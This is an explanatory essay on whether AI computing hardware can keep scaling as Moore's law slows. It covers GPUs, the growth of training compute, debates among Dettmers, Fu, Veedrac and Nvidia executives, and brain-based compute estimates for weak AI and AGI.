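# Whether computing hardware can keep scaling after Moore's law, and whether adding GPUs is enough for weak AI

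## Moore's law, GPUs and the meanings of weak AI

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the microscopic switches that make up a chip, and for about half a century manufacturers made them smaller, faster and cheaper on a schedule so regular that the whole computer industry planned around it. Transistors still shrink, but more slowly, and a new generation no longer brings the automatic fall in cost that earlier ones did. Over the same years, the computing used for artificial intelligence (AI) has still grown much faster than a doubling every two years, largely because companies buy more chips, design them for AI and run them together for longer.

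### Three quantities under one name

Gordon Moore's observation, made while he ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, was at first about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the expense of silicon and packaging, so each component gets cheaper. Past some point, a crowded chip is more likely to contain a defect, so the share of working chips falls and the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest point at about 50 components per chip. That number was roughly doubling every year, and he extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The End of Moore's Law* that the chart behind this forecast had only four real data points.

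In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revisited the forecast and attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. Moore expected design to contribute only one more factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This is the version people now call Moore's law.

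The term "Moore's law" has since come to cover at least three quantities: transistor density, transistors per chip and cost per transistor. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, rises only when transistors shrink or sit closer together. Manufacturers can increase the number of transistors per chip without raising density by making the chip bigger. Higher density does not always lower the cost per transistor, because a new manufacturing process may raise the cost of each square millimetre enough to cancel the saving from using less area.

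Transistor density does seem to have kept rising after the cost per transistor stopped falling. Zvi Or-Bach, who heads the chip company MonolithIC 3D, cites a 2023 conference course in which Milind Shah of Google reported that cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28 nm process node and has stayed flat since. (A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Newer node names, such as "3 nm", no longer measure any physical feature.) Or-Bach's company works on stacked chips, an alternative to shrinking transistors, so the finding suits his business, but the figures are Google's. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass-producing 28 nm chips in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, and density has kept rising since then.

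### Dennard scaling and the turn to parallel processors

Transistors also used to need proportionally less power as they shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Reducing a transistor's length and width by 30 per cent cuts its area by about half. If its voltage falls in the same proportion, it switches about 40 per cent faster and uses half the power. A chip could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run faster without running hotter. Existing programs sped up with every generation of chips without being rewritten.

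The rule failed in the mid-2000s because designers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as its switching voltage is lowered. Transistors kept shrinking, but a chip with twice as many, all running faster, would have overheated. Manufacturers held the speed roughly steady and used the extra transistors to put more processors, or cores, on the same chip.

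Several processors can match one faster processor only if the work divides between them. When a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster, and much ordinary software reaches a similar limit early. As a result, performance growth has slowed. The Google engineer Jeffrey Dean (2019) reports in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* that general-purpose processors doubled in performance every year and a half from 1985 to 2003 and every two years from then until 2010. By the time he wrote, engineers expected the next doubling to take twenty years.

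### What a GPU does

Some computing work can be split almost perfectly into parts that run at the same time. When a computer draws a scene on a screen, for example, it can work out most pixels without reference to their neighbours. Companies such as Nvidia had developed a chip for this work, the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. A GPU has far more units that add and multiply than an ordinary processor, but lacks much of the machinery that an ordinary processor uses to run a single complicated program quickly.

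Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, suit GPUs because much of their arithmetic can be done in parallel. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a grid of stored numbers, called parameters, and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, and takes about a million multiplications and a million additions for every example. None of the 1,000 outputs depends on the others, so a GPU can compute them at the same time, though the layers still have to run in order.

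Dean adds that neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic and use only a handful of operations, so a designer can simplify the chip further. Google calculated that running a new speech-recognition network on ordinary processors could require doubling the number of computers in its data centres, so it began to design its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit. From here on, "GPU" also covers such AI accelerators, except where the type matters.

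Some charts present the gains from GPUs as a continuation of Moore's law by plotting calculations per second per dollar. Brooks objects that this is not the quantity Moore's law originally described. He is right about the definition, though a buyer of computing may reasonably care more about performance per dollar than about transistor counts.

Training a model means running examples through it and adjusting its parameters after each batch until its errors are small. A single GPU would take far too long to train a large model, so developers use a cluster of many GPUs, joined by a fast network so that they can work on one task. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU processes its own share of the examples, and then all of them combine their adjustments before the next step. Dean thinks faster chips would not remove the need for clusters, because researchers would use the extra speed to attempt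 larger models. *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, by Robi Rahman, compares a Google model trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model trained on 16,384.

### The four factors of training compute

Computing work has a unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. The European Commission (2025), whose rules for AI developers depend partly on this total, offers them a formula for estimating it:

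training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip could perform if its arithmetic units were never idle. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real task achieves. *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, puts utilisation at around 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

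Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips of that speed running for 10⁷ seconds (116 days) would perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer can also estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as many operations. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the standard kind of language model, a rule that both the European Commission and Epoch AI use. At that rate, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

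Of the four factors, only peak speed depends directly on denser transistors, and it can also rise through a better chip layout or a lower-precision number format. The number of chips depends on money, factories and electricity. Utilisation depends on memory, networks and software, and time depends on how long a developer is prepared to wait. Even if transistors never improved again, a developer could multiply the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by ten by using 100,000 of the same chips, provided that utilisation did not fall.

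Growing by adding chips would be expensive. Ten times as many identical chips cost roughly ten times as much and draw roughly ten times the power, whereas denser transistors used to deliver more computing for about the same money. Slower gains in transistor density therefore affect the number of chips indirectly, through price and power, even though the two are separate in the formula.

### How training compute has grown

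Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of about 120 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Until 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. After 2010, as researchers took up deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), it doubled about every six months. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These used 10 to 100 times as much computing as the prevailing trend, and their training compute doubled about every ten months.

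Over ten years, doubling every two years multiplies computing by 32, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million.

The early slope is estimated from only 19 systems. Sevilla and colleagues also relied partly on judgement to put the very large models in a separate group, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The acceleration itself looks solid, since the doubling times hardly change if the new era starts in 2012 instead of 2010.

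Epoch AI has measured what drove the growth in training compute since 2018, using 63 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Total training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and peak speed per chip 1.41-fold. These three rates multiply to somewhat less than the total because the data have gaps in different places. Utilisation may also have risen by 10% a year, but only 22 of the models had usable figures.

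A yearly factor of 1.41 means that the individual chip doubled in performance every two years, the old pace of Moore's law, though better transistors were only part of the reason. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement accounts for about a quarter of the growth from the three factors. The rest came from using more chips and running them for longer. Runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate indefinitely, because ten more years of 1.53-fold annual growth would turn a 100-day run into one of 19 years. Growth would then depend mostly on the number of chips, and so on how fast companies can make, pay for and power them.

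### Weak AI and general intelligence

The vocabulary for what a model can do, as distinct from how much computing it receives, is unsettled. The philosopher John Searle introduced the contrast between weak and strong AI in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, to separate claims about minds rather than levels of ability. Strong AI was the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and weak AI was the more modest thesis that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Later writers applied the label to machines, so weak AI in Searle's sense now usually means a machine that simulates thought without having a mind. Such a machine would still count as weak if it outperformed every human at every task.

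In engineering and journalism, "weak AI" more often means narrow AI, a system for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising speech. This definition depends on the system's range of tasks, regardless of whether it has a mind.

The similar term "weakly general AI" refers to broad rather than narrow ability. It comes from a long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where it means a single system that passes a fixed set of quite different tests, so a program that only plays chess could not qualify, however well it played.

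Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Some authors also include physical work. AGI is a much more demanding standard than weakly general AI, because a fixed set of tests covers only a small part of that range.

Unless qualified, "weak AI" here means AI that does useful intellectual tasks but lacks the full range of human ability. This definition is somewhat broader than that of narrow AI. It includes a chess program, and also a chatbot that translates, writes code and summarises contracts but falls short of people at other tasks.

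Hardware and ability therefore raise separate questions. The first is whether the computing available for AI can keep growing now that transistors no longer get denser and cheaper at the old pace. The second is how far that growth alone can take AI, to weak AI only or all the way to AGI. Someone might expect clusters to grow for decades and never produce AGI, or expect the growth to stop soon and think that existing chips already suffice for weak AI.

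## Two views on whether AI hardware can keep scaling

Forecasts that AI will run out of hardware have appeared regularly since Moore's law began to slow. The main ones share an argument with three premises:

1. AI has improved mainly because chips have improved.
2. Chips are ceasing to improve.
3. Without better chips, each further step costs many times more than the one before, so developers soon reach a step they cannot pay for.

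The engineer Eric Holloway made this argument in *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019), on the website Mind Matters, and called its end point "peak AI". *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), in the magazine Asterisk, presented a more careful version. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers made a more sweeping one in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Their opponents mostly accept that transistors no longer improve as they used to, but they expect AI to get more computing through better software, larger machines and more money.

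### What AI owes to better chips

Holloway was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to improve itself without limit, and began by attributing recent progress to GPUs and the mass of data on the internet. The methods were old. Backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to correct each parameter of a neural network, came out of control theory in the 1960s, and researchers applied it to neural networks in the 1970s. The convolutional network, a design that suits images, dates from the 1980s.

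He supported this history with a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the thing one wants to know, X a dataset that carries information about it, and Z anything a program computes from X alone. Then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information that X carries about Y. Processing a dataset can lose information about Y but cannot add any. Holloway concluded that AI can improve only by taking in more data. If the supply of data is unlimited, what remains is the speed at which a machine can process it, and that depends on chips.

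The theorem is sound, but it shows only that a dataset limits what a program can learn from it. Existing programs may be far below that limit. For example, a collection of photographs may contain enough information to tell a wolf from a husky even if a poor program still confuses them. A better program could do much better with the same photographs.

Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, also credits GPUs with almost all innovation in AI. His example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom. Its developers could train it only because they wrote software to run convolutions on several GPUs at once.

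When the user johnnyb posted Holloway's article to the technology forum Slashdot, in a post titled *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?*, several readers replied that hardware was not the bottleneck. One reasoned that faster hardware only produces the same answers sooner, so if speed were the problem, very intelligent but slow programs would already exist. This objection now looks weak, because developers used the extra speed to train larger models that could do things the smaller ones could not. Still, neither Holloway nor Dettmers measured how much of the progress came from chips and how much from better methods.

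### Whether chips are ceasing to improve

Holloway argued that Moore's law requires transistors to keep shrinking, which they cannot do forever, and that an exponential trend can hit its limit suddenly. He quoted a 2016 magazine report in which Intel suggested that silicon transistors could shrink for only another five years. Once processors stopped improving, he argued, AI would either stop improving too or bring ever smaller returns. Peak AI is the point at which further improvement no longer repays the investment.

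Those five years ended in 2021, and transistor density has risen since, though slowly. Even with a later date, Holloway's argument would still treat smaller transistors as the only way to get better processors, and better processors as the only way to get more computing. Slashdot readers objected that manufacturers could stack transistors in layers or change materials. Developers can also get more computing by buying more processors.

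Asterisk took such alternatives seriously. It estimated that two physical limits, heat and the light used to print circuits, would end the shrinking of transistors by about 2030. Stacking could still multiply density by at least ten by then, and special-purpose chips might add up to another factor of ten. Switches that are not transistors, such as optical ones, could add a factor of five to a thousand, or might never work outside the laboratory.

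Within these ranges, the peak speed of a GPU could rise about 100,000-fold from its 2022 level if stacking kept Moore's law going until 2040. In a more pessimistic scenario, it would rise 100-fold by 2030 and then stay flat for a decade. The essay also differed from Holloway's article in not treating the end of scaling as the end of AI progress. After scaling ended, AI might enter a slump or advance faster through new methods.

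Dettmers considers data movement more important than transistor size. A processor keeps data in several stores called caches, with the smallest closest to the arithmetic units. The larger caches use the same kind of circuit but respond more slowly because the data travel further. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but data movement only somewhat more efficient, so memory has come to fill almost all of the chip. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about ten thousand times the peak speed of an H100, but memory could not supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

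In his view, GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, designers have added what he calls one-off features, which bring a large gain once and little afterward. These include circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers (Nvidia's Tensor Cores) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips beside the processor. They also include shorter number formats, which went from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. He thinks the 4-bit format exhausts this method, because further changes would only trade memory against speed. The remaining options are better HBM, cheaper ways to assemble chips from smaller pieces, and improvements to whole racks of GPUs, which he expects to run out in 2026 or 2027.

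NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the 4-bit format trains a large language model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers do, and has three times the peak speed for running models. Dettmers can fairly call this the last of the big features, since he had included it in his list of them.

His date of 2018 is harder to defend. Shayne Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that, since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. By that estimate, buyers were still getting more for their money well after 2018. Some of the improvement may come from the features Dettmers lists, so it does not refute his prediction that they will run out.

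### The cost of the next step

The claim about cost starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. Asterisk used one that OpenAI found in 2020, in which multiplying training compute by ten lowers the error by about 11%. Six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute, would roughly halve the error.

Dettmers believes that most fields follow the same pattern, in which linear progress needs exponential resources. New ideas in a mature field overlap with old ones, so each refinement adds less. He points out that experimental physicists have built machines that cost billions of dollars and have mostly used them to rule out theories.

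Dettmers accepts that scaling works but argues that falling prices used to hide its cost. Suppose each equal step in quality takes ten times as much computing as the last. If the price of computing falls tenfold between steps, every step might cost $100 million. If the price stays the same, the steps cost $100 million, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Dettmers thinks the industry has moved from the first situation to the second. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement became physically infeasible.

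Scaling was harder in the past than he describes. Faster chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth that Epoch AI measured, so the cost of the largest training runs was already rising exponentially. Companies paid that cost, but it is unclear how long they can continue.

Almost a year after the essay, growth had not stopped. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that 60 gigawatts of data centres were under construction and that 2027 would add 50 gigawatts, though it considered growth in 2028 less certain. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 news article in Transformer, found little hard evidence that making models bigger would soon stop improving them. Dettmers's later deadline, the end of 2027, has not yet passed.

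### The memory forecast for 2030

An essay in Asterisk gives a numerical example for one version of the pessimistic case. For a model that trains for six months at 60% utilisation, it attributes the other 40% of the time, about two and a half months, to moving data between the GPU and its memory.

The time this takes is the amount of data moved divided by memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data. If the amount moved grows in step with training compute, then compute can grow only as fast as bandwidth, or the transfers will take up more and more of the run. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while peak arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. At the same rate, bandwidth would grow by these factors from 2023:

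- by 2030: 30^(7/20) ≈ 3.3
- by 2040: 30^(17/20) ≈ 18

The published limits were 3 and 17, compared with 631-fold growth by 2030 if the trend in AI computing continued. The essay also allowed the transfer time to double, which should double the limits to about 6.6 and 36, but the published numbers seem to leave this out. With either set of limits, training compute would grow less than tenfold before the end of the decade.

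It took a few years to pass that mark. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a possible training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and about 500 times as large as the largest to date. These ratios imply that the largest run was already about 20 times the size of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model when the Asterisk essay appeared. At the fivefold annual growth that Heffernan reports from Epoch AI, a threefold increase takes about eight months.

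The forecast was conditional on memory bandwidth setting the limit, and the outcome shows that it did not set the limit in this way. The most likely reason is that every GPU comes with its own memory. Ten GPUs have ten times the total memory bandwidth of one, so a developer who buys more chips increases computing power and memory bandwidth together. Each GPU can also fetch a parameter once and use it for many examples, so the amount of data moved need not grow in proportion to the arithmetic.

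Asterisk had considered buying many more GPUs but dismissed the idea because of the time lost to memory access. The essay's caveats proved more accurate than this dismissal. It described FlashAttention, which computes one part of a language model with fewer trips to memory and had tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. If such methods loosened the memory limit tenfold or more, the essay said, training compute could still grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030.

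### Speed that goes unused

The most direct reply to Dettmers came a week later from Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads work at the company Together AI on kernels, the small programs that carry out a GPU's calculations. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but argues that developers are nowhere near them. Leading training runs, such as those for the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% utilisation, and inference, the stage when models answer users' requests, often achieves less than 10%.

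The training figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculated about 37% for the same DeepSeek model. Both figures could be right, because DeepSeek did much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit ones. If the 37% is a share of the 16-bit peak, it equals about 18% of the 8-bit peak.

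Even on Fu's figure, the room for improvement is finite. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50%, a gain developers can make only once, would make training 2.5 times as fast. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could bring another factor of 1.9, for a total of nearly five. Training compute has recently been growing by that much every year. The order-of-magnitude gain promised in the company's summary would require newer chips as well as better software.

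Inference leaves more computing capacity unused, but programmers can't recover all of it. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that a GPU generating text usually waits for memory, so its utilisation is low even when the software is good. When the software is immature, programmers can gain much more. The same page reports that output per GPU rose 110-fold in 26 days on one AMD chip running a new DeepSeek model, though this reflects how poor the first version was as much as how good the last one is.

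Fu's other main point is that models lag behind the available hardware. The models in use when he wrote had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had hardly begun to contribute. If he is right, models would keep improving for a while even if no one designed a better GPU. Dettmers could accept this, since he also expected another year or two of scaling.

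Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues more broadly in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the biggest gains come from designing the model, the kernels and the chip together. In his view, the doublings from each then multiply to a factor of 100. That would take between six and seven doublings. He gives the example of DeepSeek, which shaped parts of its model to fit a particular generation of Nvidia chips.

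Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* Dettmers again stressed the cost of moving data between memory and processor, known as the von Neumann bottleneck, while Fu again stressed the performance that developers leave unused. They were much closer on practice. Both cared more about whether AI is useful and widely adopted than about whether it reaches a single threshold of general intelligence, and both urged people to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Fu said that agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming. If he is right, AI is already helping developers use more of the hardware's performance.

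Dettmers's later work fits Fu's argument better than his own title suggests. *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) describes software from his laboratory that stores a language model at 1.5 bits per parameter, using about a tenth of the memory needed at the usual 16 bits. An agent optimised the kernels for Apple computers with no human feedback. Dettmers still rejects the idea that the future of research belongs to whoever has the most GPUs, and he offers the software as evidence. The software is also evidence that existing chips had a lot of unused capacity.

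### The room that physics leaves

A different reply is that physics allows far more improvement than the industry's official roadmaps include. The blogger Veedrac argued this in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and assessed how the argument had held up in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. He had also argued that transistor density was following its old trend with surprising regularity, and that if chips did stop improving, rich companies and governments could still pay for much larger machines.

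To show how much room was left, he imagined a block of silicon 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres thick, with 100 layers of transistors at the density the industry expected for 2028. It would hold about 100 trillion transistors, still with around two billion atoms per transistor. For the economics, he supposed that someone spent $10 billion on a model, including $2 billion on silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. At $20,000 each, that would buy 100,000 of the most advanced wafers.

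He also considered how large a computer could become before delays between its parts mattered. Neighbouring neurons take roughly 1/200 of a second to pass on a signal, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. He estimated that a computer would have to be about the size of the Moon for signals between its parts to take that long.

Calculations like these show what physics permits, but not when such hardware could be built or what it would cost. Veedrac said that he attached no timeline to his economic expectations. Someone could accept all the calculations and still believe, as Dettmers does, that progress will stall in 2027 because nobody can yet manufacture such hardware at a reasonable cost.

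When he later graded his optimistic case, Veedrac conceded that the evidence on transistor density now favoured those who saw Moore's law in trouble. He had not foreseen how serious the problem would become with SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor chip. SRAM cells did not shrink at all between two recent TSMC generations. In its roadmap, the industry had moved one milestone for finer circuits from 2028 to 2033. He left open whether this reflected a plateau or whether easier gains elsewhere had let manufacturers put off the hard step.

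He also trusted new memory technologies too much. In 2021 there were so many candidates to replace ordinary memory chips that he was almost certain at least one would succeed. Little has been heard of most of them since, and he now thinks he gave too little weight to how rarely such inventions succeed. He also regrets relying so much on a Tesla supercomputer whose custom chip later failed.

He stood by his claims about size and money. Companies have built much larger systems, broadly as he described, though in smaller steps. He answered "Yeah" to the prediction that funding could grow and buy far more computing. He still believes that memory can scale in principle, and ordinary memory chips have improved at about a doubling per decade, slightly faster than he expected. He called stacking transistors in many layers too speculative to judge.

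Veedrac may be lenient in grading his own work, but these concessions go against his thesis, which makes them more credible. He consistently overestimated progress in the smallest components and was about right on budgets and large machines.

### The rack as a single processor

Nvidia's executives have said both that Moore's law is dead and that their products outpace it. Chief executive Jensen Huang has declared it dead several times since 2017, usually when customers complained about prices, according to TechSpot. In September 2022, just after Nvidia introduced a $1,599 graphics card, he was asked about the cost, Digital Trends reported. He answered that chips no longer deliver twice the performance for the same money every year and a half, according to the fuller account in Slashdot's *'Moore's Law Is Dead,' Says Nvidia CEO*. Mark Papermaster, the technology chief of Nvidia's rival AMD,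 disputed the claim that Moore's law is dead.

In January 2025 Huang told TechCrunch that Nvidia's systems were progressing "way faster than Moore's Law". Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* reports that he put the gain at a thousandfold in ten years, or about a doubling every year. He attributed the gain to designing the chip, the system, the software libraries and the algorithms at the same time.

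The two statements are compatible because the first is about the cost of transistors and the second is about the speed of a complete system. But Nvidia profits from both, since the first justifies high prices and the second gives customers a reason to pay them.

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, agrees with Dettmers about where past gains in GPU performance came from but disagrees about whether engineers will find more. In TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law*, he says that engineers once relied on the physics of smaller transistors and now have to invent new ingredients for every processor. Dettmers would call these ingredients one-off features. Dally reports that single-GPU inference became 1,000 times as fast in a decade.

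Michael Kagan, the company's chief technology officer, extends the argument from single chips to larger systems. In Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan*, he says that Moore's law is "not quite running anymore" as a matter of physics, and that what Nvidia now calls a GPU is a rack that takes a forklift to move. The rack holds 72 GPUs in 36 computers, with connections and software that let a program treat them as one processor. He also describes a whole data centre as a single unit of computing.

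The network matters because the GPUs have to exchange results. In Kagan's example, a task that takes one GPU a second could take a thousand GPUs a millisecond. If some messages arrive late, every GPU waits. With an erratic network, it may be worth splitting the task among only ten GPUs. Kagan co-founded the networking company Mellanox, which Nvidia bought for $7 billion, so he is not a neutral judge of how much networks matter.

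Building a bigger machine addresses only part of the pessimistic case. Joining 72 GPUs lets a developer finish sooner or train a larger model, but the buyer still pays for all 72, so each calculation gets cheaper only to the extent that the GPUs spend less time waiting. Dettmers agrees that rack design matters, but he thinks there is essentially one best design and that every large company will soon have found it.

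### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement comes from how people measure price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. A chip that handles 4-bit numbers at twice the speed of 8-bit ones has doubled its measured performance, but the buyer gets the full benefit only if a model trains equally well with the shorter numbers. Dettmers can therefore attribute a rising curve to features that are running out, while Nvidia presents the same curve as a trend. Measuring the gains from shorter numbers separately would show how much of the rise can continue.

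It is harder to tell from the record whether designers have run out of features. A list like Dettmers's would have been shorter in 2018, which is some reason to expect more, but number formats, at least, cannot shrink below one bit. The first real test will be the chips that follow the 4-bit generation. If their speed per dollar rises only as fast as better memory and packaging allow, Dettmers will have been right about chips, regardless of how AI progresses.

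Either camp could also be wrong about why hardware speed goes unused. Utilisation of 20% in training may result from poor software, as Fu believes, or from the unavoidable time spent moving data, as Dettmers's argument implies. Large, lasting speedups in already well-tuned programs on the same hardware would support Fu's view.

Growth also depends on funding. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year, the cost of the largest run rises about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion run would be followed three years later by one costing about $38 billion. Veedrac's best prediction was that people would find the money, and so far they have. Even without a physical limit, growth would slow, as the pessimists expect, if investors declined to triple the budget again one year.

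## Two claims about what more hardware can achieve

How long investors keep paying for larger clusters depends on what they expect the computing to achieve. Many people in the field believe that existing hardware, or hardware due within a few years, is enough for weak AI. Many also believe that hardware alone will never produce general intelligence. Arguments for the first claim draw on comparisons with the brain and the history of which AI methods succeeded, while arguments for the second draw on what today's models fail to learn.

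### The brain as a yardstick

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do the work of a brain. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

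10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with that of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to one running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the chess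 result is consistent with the estimate but doesn't really test it.

Moravec had raised his estimate twice by 1998. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he estimated the requirement at 10¹² operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he based the estimate on the retina for the first time, scaling up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³. For the 1998 figure he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The requirement was now a hundred times the 1974 figure, and the expected date had moved from the 1980s to about 2030.

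Other methods give different estimates. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), estimated 10¹⁶ instructions per second by counting signals between groups of neurons. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. That looks like a slip, since a ratio smaller than Moravec's would make his figure too large. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several such methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

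A single H100, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is now within the range of these estimates. It costs far more than a home computer, and a FLOP is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions. Still, his hardware forecast was close, and he made it when newspapers and scientific magazines were warning that progress in electronics might end within a decade. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also started from estimates of the brain's processing power, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. His forecast depends much more on software than Moravec's hardware forecast does.

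These figures describe how fast a brain runs, but a model also has to learn. Thirty years is nearly 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²³ by age thirty. The earlier example's training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used about 400 times as much computation, or about four times as much on Sandberg's higher estimate. If the amount of computation alone determined ability, such a model should already match an educated adult at every intellectual task. It does not, so either the model uses its computation less efficiently or the person is born with a good deal that evolved earlier.

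Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for both possibilities in a 2020 forecast of when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimates of the training compute this might take ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount one brain performs while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the amount performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Because these estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, her forecast depended mostly on judgement. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

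### The record of AI on faster machines

Moravec also argued from history that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get access to faster hardware. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, yet most AI researchers kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second. Money was short and the number of research groups grew, so the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the computing power available to each AI program doubled every year, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

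Hanson replied that chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting were fields that many AI researchers had avoided because processor speed seemed to limit them. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew, and Hanson said Moravec had given no reason to think that faster chips would help there. Moravec answered that most human know-how is unconscious and would itself take enormous computing to reproduce. Language models have since largely supported his view, since they learn facts by training on text, which takes a great deal of computing, and programmers don't have to enter the facts by hand. They also need a great deal of text written by people.

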